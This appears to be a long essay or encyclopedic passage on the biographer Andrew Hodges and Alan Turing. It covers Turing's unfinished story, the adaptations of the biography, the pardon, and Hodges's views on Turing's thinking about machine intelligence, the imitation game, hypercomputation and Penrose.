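In July 2026 the literary scholar Sarah Dillon published the first full study of a short story that Turing left unfinished. The story fills six handwritten pages in the archive of King's College, Cambridge. In it, Alec Pryce, a scientist famous for an invention called "Pryce's buoy", picks up Ron Miller, an unemployed young man who needs money. The manuscript breaks off in mid-sentence while they are in a restaurant.

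Long before, Hodges had quoted from the story in the biography and taken Pryce as a self-portrait of Turing. Hodges wrote in an essay on his website that Turing had modelled it on Angus Wilson's fiction and that only the first pages survive. King's College, Cambridge had displayed the story in an exhibition as a near-autobiographical work. Wilson knew Turing and supplied a commendation for the cover of the first British edition of the biography.

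According to the University of Cambridge's *Alan Turing's story*, Dillon added a complete transcription and a line-by-line comparison with Wilson's novel *Hemlock and After*. She found that Turing had followed one section of the novel closely, borrowing its order of events, some of its phrasing and its technique of moving between the characters' minds. He went further than Wilson by letting Ron think about his own social world, including an effeminate acquaintance who does better with rich men. The novel came out in July 1952, which supports her dating of the story to late 1952 or early 1953, some months after the trial.

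Dillon reads the story as a direct fictional version of the encounter in late 1951 that led to Turing's arrest. Her discovery is also a reason for some caution, because if Turing borrowed the sequence of events from a novel, a biographer cannot safely use that sequence to reconstruct what happened in Manchester.

In other respects the study strengthens Hodges's portrait. Dillon wants to correct the humourless, isolated Turing of *The Imitation Game*, and Hodges had already portrayed a livelier man. The novelist Rudy Rucker, who drew on the biography for his own fictional Turing, wrote in *What was Alan Turing like* (2010) that he enjoyed "what an odd-ball rebellious proto-hacker Alan was". Turing's manuscript also partly answers Hampshire's second doubt. Turing chose to write about a gay scientist much like himself after his conviction, so the subject was evidently on his mind and not only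 on his biographer's.

### Stage, screen and music

Hugh Whitemore based his play *Breaking the Code* (1986) on the biography. Derek Jacobi played Turing in London and New York, and in the 1996 television film. Wadham College also lists a BBC *Horizon* documentary, first shown in March 1992, and the work of the artist Eduardo Paolozzi. Hodges discussed Paolozzi's Turing prints in an illustrated talk in 2000.

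The film *The Imitation Game* (2014) reached a far larger audience. Hodges's only contribution to it was the book on which it was based. While the film was in production, he said publicly that the script exaggerated Turing's relationship with Joan Clarke, a fellow codebreaker and briefly his fiancée.

Hodges's account of the codebreaking also differs from the film's. He told SpyCast that there was no single moment when Enigma was broken, whereas in the film Turing's machine succeeds on one dramatic night. The machine, called the bombe, drew on Polish work and on an important idea from Turing's colleague Gordon Welchman. The first one was running by March 1940. Once someone had correctly guessed about 25 letters of a message, the bombe could test roughly a million Enigma settings within hours, rejecting those that contradicted the guess.

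This recovered the settings for one message. To read the rest, the codebreakers had to learn how operators hid each message's settings inside the message. The navy made this especially difficult, and its operators also chose three rotors from eight instead of five, which gave 336 possible arrangements instead of 60. Turing's section needed captured papers to make real progress in 1941. In February 1942, the Atlantic U-boats added a fourth rotor. By the end of the war, the British had 211 bombes.

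Critics have also faulted the film's treatment of sexuality. *'Mother says I'm just an odd duck'* (2019), an article in the *Journal of Science & Popular Culture*, treats the film's "gay boffin" as part of a continuing anxiety about a homosexual war hero, and contrasts the film with other works of the period that challenged the silence.

Hodges was much more closely involved in *A Man from the Future*. The BBC had commissioned the Pet Shop Boys, Neil Tennant and Chris Lowe, to write a piece for the Proms, its summer concert season. The duo knew his book and called him, and the three created the work in 2012 and 2013. "They used my words, and so got it right, I think", Hodges said later. Juliet Stevenson narrated the first performance on 23 July 2014, with the BBC Singers and the BBC Concert Orchestra, and Radio 3 broadcast it live.

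The duo later reworked the piece with more electronics and new string arrangements. Hodges's website dates this version to 4 October 2026, the day the BBC broadcast it, but the band's news page, which carries Pet Shop Boys' *A Man From The Future* (2014), gives 9 October as the album's release date. *Pet Shop Boys announce Alan Turing album* (Sugg, 2026) announced both dates in advance. The Irish Times' *A Man from the Future review* (2026) called it a "wonderful album" and asked why it had taken so long. That month the duo joined Hodges on stage at the Imperial War Museum North in Manchester to talk about Turing.

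### The apology and the pardon

In 2009 thousands of people signed a petition asking the British government to apologise for its treatment of Turing, Dacey reported in *Thousands demand apology for Turing tragedy*. Hodges told Laughmaths that he disagreed with the wording because it was too specific to Turing and ignored the hundreds of thousands of others in a similar position. Since 1973 he had seen Turing's case as an extreme example of what the law did to people in general, and he disliked the idea that the country had to rescue a great scientist. He suspected that Turing would have objected to the whole system instead of seeking an excuse for himself.

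Prime Minister Gordon Brown's reply won over Hodges, who called it "very, very, good" because Brown brought in the wider injustice and connected the issues much as Hodges had in the biography.

He was less impressed by the royal pardon of December 2013. He told the *Guardian* that he could see no good legal principle in it, since it suggested that a sufficiently valuable person should be above the law that applied to everyone else. Reforming the law for all gay people mattered far more to him. He would have preferred the government to release its files on Turing's secret Cold War work. Those files might also help settle his disagreement with Hampshire. Parliament partly met his objection in 2017, when it extended posthumous pardons to other men convicted under the abolished laws. The last track of *A Man from the Future* includes Brown's apology and the pardon.

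## The Turing website, essays and talks on machine intelligence

Hodges set out his later thinking about Turing on a website, in a short book and an encyclopedia entry, and in many articles and talks. In much of this work, he tried to work out when and why Turing changed his mind about what machines could do. In 1936 Turing proved that there are problems that no machine can solve, yet by 1950 he was arguing that a machine could think.

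### The website and the later books

Hodges started turing.org.uk in September 1995 as an electronic extension of the biography, and the site has had its own domain since 1997. In *About this website*, he explains that he writes and designs all of it and pays for the hosting, and he begs students not to ask him to do their college assignments. The home page links to updates to the biography, his own articles, and scans and transcripts of Turing's documents with a full bibliography. The site also has a "scrapbook" of informal pages on subjects such as Enigma and who invented the computer.

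Some parts of the site are more current than others. Hodges's guide to his articles, *My publications on Alan Turing*, links to a podcast from 2026. His longer list with the same title includes no article later than 2012 and omits a book he co-edited in 2016. The date of a page therefore matters to anyone using the site for recent scholarship.

Ray Monk commissioned Hodges's short book *Turing: A Natural Philosopher* (1997) for a series on great philosophers, and Orion reissued it in 2021. Hodges then wrote the entry on Turing for the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, which published it in 2002 and an update in 2013. In that entry he remarks that Turing may have been "not really a philosopher at all", but a mathematician who had something to offer philosophers. *The Once and Future Turing* (2016), which Hodges edited with the mathematician S. Barry Cooper, contains fifteen new essays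 by scientists who work on subjects Turing touched, including one by Penrose on modelling the mathematical mind.

### The case for 1941

In his 1936 paper, Turing based the internal states of his machine on the "states of mind" of a person calculating. Hodges argues in *Alan Turing and the Turing Test* (2008) that this does not make the paper an early argument for artificial intelligence, because Turing considered only a mind following a definite method and did not discuss imagination or initiative.

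Two years later, in his doctoral thesis at Princeton, Turing turned to what a mind does when it is not following a method. He started from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931, which showed how to construct, for any consistent set of axioms and rules rich enough for arithmetic, a true statement that the rules cannot prove. A mathematician can apparently see that the statement is true and add it as a new axiom, but the enlarged system then has an unprovable truth of its own. Turing studied what happens when one keeps adding axioms in this way. He called the ability to see such truths "intuition", and Hodges thinks Turing left open the possibility that it was uncomputable. The logician Solomon Feferman regarded the thesis as a diversion from Turing's main work, but Hodges sees it as the natural next step.

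After the war, uncomputable intuition disappears from Turing's writing. Hodges believes that Turing probably decided in about 1941 that computation could account for all thought, including the kind that seems least mechanical. His evidence is as follows:

- Around 1941 Turing began discussing chess-playing machines with colleagues at Bletchley Park, where codebreaking machinery was already outdoing human intuition at some tasks.
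- In his 1946 plan for a computer, he wrote that a machine might show intelligence if one accepted that it would occasionally make serious mistakes.
- In a lecture in February 1947, he connected these mistakes with Gödel's theorem.
- In a 1948 report, he quoted a book by Dorothy Sayers that he had been reading in 1941, and gave 1940 as the date until which machines had done only very simple jobs.

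None of these documents records a change of mind in 1941. Hodges admits that Turing wrote very little about his own intellectual development, and qualifies the date with "probably". The papers show only that Turing took intuition seriously in 1938 and had an argument for doing without it by early 1947.

The talk about chess is weak evidence for anything more exact. Chess is a finite game, so a machine with enough time could find the best move by trying every possibility. Someone could expect machines to play chess well and still believe that mathematical insight was uncomputable. Bishop (2010), in *The Imitation Game*, also says Turing was thinking about machine intelligence by 1941. He relies on Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who disagree with Hodges about much else, so the date of Turing's interest is fairly secure. But Hodges only infers that Turing gave up uncomputable intuition at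 the same time. In the encyclopedia he is more cautious and describes Turing as emerging with this conviction in 1945.

### "Fair play" and the imitation game

A well-known objection to machine intelligence is based on Gödel's theorem. A computer works by rules, so there are true statements it cannot prove. A human mathematician can see that they are true. Therefore, the objection goes, no computer can do everything a mathematician can.

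Turing's answer was that mathematicians make mistakes. A program can judge every mathematical statement only if it is sometimes wrong, and people are in the same position. In the 1947 lecture he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and he asked for "fair play" for the machine, which meant holding it to the standard we apply to people.

This is a good reply to the objection. It removes one supposed proof that machines can't think, though it does not prove that they can. Penrose has argued at length that human error is irrelevant, because he believes that mathematical truths exist independently of us and that mathematicians can grasp them. The logician Martin Davis sides with Turing.

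In 1950 Turing proposed the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought that if the computer wins, we should credit it with intelligence, since outward behaviour is also our only evidence of intelligence in other people. Hodges argues that the game was essentially the "fair play" principle with dramatic detail added, and that it therefore grew out of Turing's struggle with Gödel's theorem.

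That is probably only half of the origin of Turing's 1950 imitation game. Bishop quotes a passage from the 1948 report in which a weak chess player plays either another weak player or someone working through a chess program by hand, and may find it hard to tell which. Turing said he had tried a version of this. The chess experiment is much closer in form to the 1950 game and has no connection with Gödel.

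The 1948 report also contains Turing's ideas about how to build an intelligent machine. He thought intelligence needed "discipline", which a computer already had, and "initiative", which it might acquire by learning. He suggested training networks of simple components, or searching among many variants as evolution does, with a human teacher looking in now and then like an "inspector of schools". Hodges stresses that Turing regarded all of this as computable. Nobody plans in detail what a trained network will do, but an ordinary computer can still run it as a program. By 1950 Turing estimated that a billion bits of storage, or about 125 megabytes, would be enough to play the imitation game reasonably well.

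Hodges admires the 1950 paper but criticizes parts of it. He thinks Turing confused readers by introducing the game with a party game in which a man pretends to be a woman, so that some of them thought the machine had to imitate a man imitating a woman. He finds "a certain lack of seriousness" in how Turing dealt with deception, since the machine may give a wrong answer to a sum to seem human, and we are not supposed to ask whether it means to deceive. He also thinks Turing assumed too much shared language and culture between judge and contestant, and that the test would miss kinds of thought that cannot be put into messages, such as those of animals.

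### The 1951 caveat

In a BBC radio talk in 1951, Turing expressed a reservation he had not made the year before. He said that a universal machine could imitate the brain only if the brain's behaviour was "in principle predictable by calculation", and mentioned that the astronomer Arthur Eddington had denied this on the grounds of quantum mechanics.

Hodges explains the difficulty using John von Neumann's account of quantum mechanics, which Turing had studied as a student. Left alone, a quantum system changes in a way that physicists can calculate. When measured, it jumps to one of several possible states, and the theory gives only the probability of each. Physicists call this jump "reduction" and still disagree about when or how it happens. If reduction plays a part in thinking, a program might be unable to reproduce what the brain does.

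Turing kept working on this. After his death, Robin Gandy described what he called the "Turing Paradox". Suppose one checks a quantum system N times a second to see if it has left its starting state. Over a very short time t, its chance of leaving is roughly proportional to t². Each interval lasts 1/N of a second, so the chance is about c/N² per check, where c is a constant, and about c/N over the full second. As N grows, this chance approaches zero, and in Gandy's words "continual observation will prevent motion". Physicists later named this the quantum Zeno effect.

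Hodges thinks Turing was probably looking for a new theory in which reduction was predictable, which would have closed the gap in his argument about the brain, but this is a guess about work Turing never finished. Hodges has slightly more evidence from Turing's last published article, from 1954, in which Turing wrote that Gödel's theorem shows the need for "common sense" and did not add that a machine could have it. Hodges concludes that Turing was most dogmatic about machine intelligence in 1950, and that nobody can know what he would have come to believe.

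### The dispute with Copeland

Copeland, who also questioned the suicide verdict, disagrees with Hodges about what Turing thought machines might do. In his 1938 thesis Turing imagined an "oracle" that answers an uncomputable question in a single step, and a Turing machine that could consult one. According to Hodges, Copeland proposed in 1998 that an oracle could be a component of a new kind of machine. In 1999 he and Proudfoot wrote in *Scientific American* that computing the uncomputable, or "hypercomputation", might be a matter of finding the right technology, and that the search had begun.

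Hodges replies by quoting Turing's statement that the oracle "cannot be a machine". He argues that the purpose of the idea was to explore what lies beyond mechanical processes, and Turing never mentioned oracles in his post-war writing about minds. A critic could answer that by "machine" Turing meant only a Turing machine, which would leave room for other kinds of device, but that would show only that Turing had not ruled them out. Hodges has the stronger argument about whether Turing foresaw them.

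They also disagree about the Church-Turing thesis, the claim that Turing machines can compute everything that one can calculate by a definite method. It is named after Turing and Alonzo Church, his doctoral supervisor, who had reached an equivalent definition slightly earlier. Copeland and Proudfoot hold that both men were talking only about a human being who applies rules, and made no claim about what physical machines can do. Hodges calls this mistaken in *Can quantum computing solve classically unsolvable problems?*, because Church, reviewing Turing's paper in 1937, defined the computable in terms of any computing machine of finite size with finite parts and gave the human calculator as one example. In notes to a Hamburg talk, *Uncomputability in the work of Alan Turing and Roger Penrose* (Hodges, 2000), he writes that Copeland "does not seem to have noticed" the passage.

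Church's review is strong evidence of what Church thought but weaker evidence of what Turing thought, because Turing neither endorsed nor contradicted Church's wording, as Hodges concedes in the encyclopedia.

Hodges credits Copeland with spotting the importance of the 1951 caveat, but objects to any suggestion that the caveat refers back to the oracle. He points out that Turing mentioned Eddington and quantum mechanics but not oracles, and here too the text supports Hodges.

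### Quantum computers and infinite precision

The paper on quantum computing, based on a talk Hodges gave in Lisbon in 2005, moves from history to whether hypercomputation is possible at all. The physicist Tien Kieu had claimed in 2001 that a quantum process could solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method of deciding whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. No Turing machine can do this for every equation. Kieu's proposal was roughly this:

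1. Square the polynomial, so that its value is never negative and is zero only at a solution.
2. Design a quantum system whose possible energies are those values.
3. Start with a simpler system in its lowest energy state and change it slowly into the designed one, so that it stays in the lowest state.
4. Measure the result repeatedly. If the lowest energy is zero, the equation has a solution.

Hodges objected that the system would have to be infinitely precise. His example is 2M² − N² = 0, which has no solution in positive whole numbers because the square root of 2 is irrational. To represent the equation physically, one must set the coefficient to exactly 2. Suppose it is 2.000006 instead. At M = 408 and N = 577, the left-hand side should be −1, but the system would give about −0.001, which looks very much like a solution. A smaller error would cause the same problem at larger numbers.

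Kieu had also suggested that quantum randomness gave his method its power. Hodges cited a 1956 result by Claude Shannon and others, who showed that a Turing machine that can toss a fair coin can compute only what an ordinary one can.

Kieu (2006), in *Reply to Andrew Hodges*, answered that most of these criticisms misread his algorithm. He wrote that any single equation requires searching only a finite range of numbers, so finite precision is enough, and that no known law of physics limits how precise one can be. But he accepted that no general method can determine the size of this range for every equation. An experimenter would therefore not know how much precision to aim for or when to trust the answer, so Hodges's practical objection remains.

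In the clearest statement of his own position, Hodges said it was better to let the Church-Turing thesis develop as physicists learn more than to treat the limits of computation as settled for ever. His condition was that anyone who relies on infinite speed or precision should say so openly.

### Penrose's claim about the mind

Penrose argues that human understanding is uncomputable. He believes that mathematicians' ability to see Gödel-type truths shows that something uncomputable happens in the brain, and he attributes it to quantum state reduction, which he thinks follows an undiscovered law. On this view, the brain is entirely physical, but a computer could never fully imitate a person.

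Hodges distinguishes Penrose's idea from Kieu's scheme. Kieu applied existing quantum mechanics and promised a device that would answer any question of a certain type. Penrose expects new laws, perhaps ones that need a geometry such as twistor space, and proposes no such device. Hodges adds that nobody can yet ask how precise Penrose's process would have to be, because nobody knows the laws. The objection about precision that defeated Kieu's scheme therefore doesn't apply to Penrose's theory, but only because the theory is not yet definite enough to test.

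In his essays on Turing, Hodges does not say that Penrose is right. He notes that many people reject the argument, and that there is wide disagreement about whether anyone really "sees" the truth of a Gödel statement. He defends Penrose on historical grounds, observing that Gödel's theorem and reduction, the two subjects Penrose connects, are the ones Turing found hardest to fit into his own theory. This is true, and it fairly answers anyone who thinks Penrose's questions eccentric. It does not support Penrose's conclusion, since on Hodges's own account Turing was probably hoping to show that reduction was computable. Hodges's long association with Penrose may explain why he treats him more gently than he treats Copeland or Kieu.

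### The Loebner contest and present-day AI

On 12 October 2008 the University of Reading hosted the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the imitation game. Hodges spoke at the accompanying symposium, and Andrew (2009), in *AISB Symposium on the Turing Test*, called his talk an "extremely detailed and sympathetic account" of Turing's life and work. Turing had predicted that by about 2000 a computer would fool an average judge at least 30 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning. The best program at Reading, Elbot, managed 25 per cent. Bishop points out that the judges split their five minutes between a person and the program, so they questioned Elbot for only about two and a half minutes. Language models have since fooled judges well over 30 per cent of the time.

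Hodges developed his contribution into "Fair play for machines", an article on the 1950 paper, which appeared in *Kybernetes* 39(3) in 2010. He took the title from Turing's 1947 lecture.

His later talks are also mainly about Turing. In the 2016 Strachey Lecture, which the University of Oxford recorded, he said that the success of the codebreaking methods had probably stimulated Turing's interest in artificial intelligence. He also read the jokes in Turing's 1950 paper as a personal message to readers that Turing was human and knew what real intelligence involved. He said almost nothing about the AI of 2016. In 2018 he joined a panel on the Oxford podcast Futuremakers for the episode *From Ada Lovelace to Alan Turing, the birth of AI?*, which discussed how the two pioneers fit into the story of AI today. In 2026 he talked about Turing's life and achievements on The Human Podcast, in the episode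 *The Extraordinary Life & Mind of Alan Turing, Revealed By His Biographer*.

Hodges came closest to commenting on current systems in 2024, when SpyCast's host wondered how excited Turing would have been by ChatGPT. Hodges called it "quite uncanny" that Turing had imagined testing a machine through text messages full of jokes and attempts to fool the reader, at a time when only a couple of computers were working anywhere. When asked about the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, he said they had a little of the flavour of Turing's test, but that machines could already do many of them. He was talking about how much Turing foresaw, and did not say whether he thinks ChatGPT is intelligent or whether its abilities count against Penrose.

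Hodges has said little about the risks of AI, which do not come up in the Strachey Lecture, on SpyCast, in the encyclopedia entry or in the 2008 essay. Turing raised them in the 1951 radio talk that also contains the caveat about quantum mechanics. If a machine could think, he said, it might think more intelligently than we do, "and then where should we be?" When Hodges discusses that talk in his essays, he concentrates on the physics.
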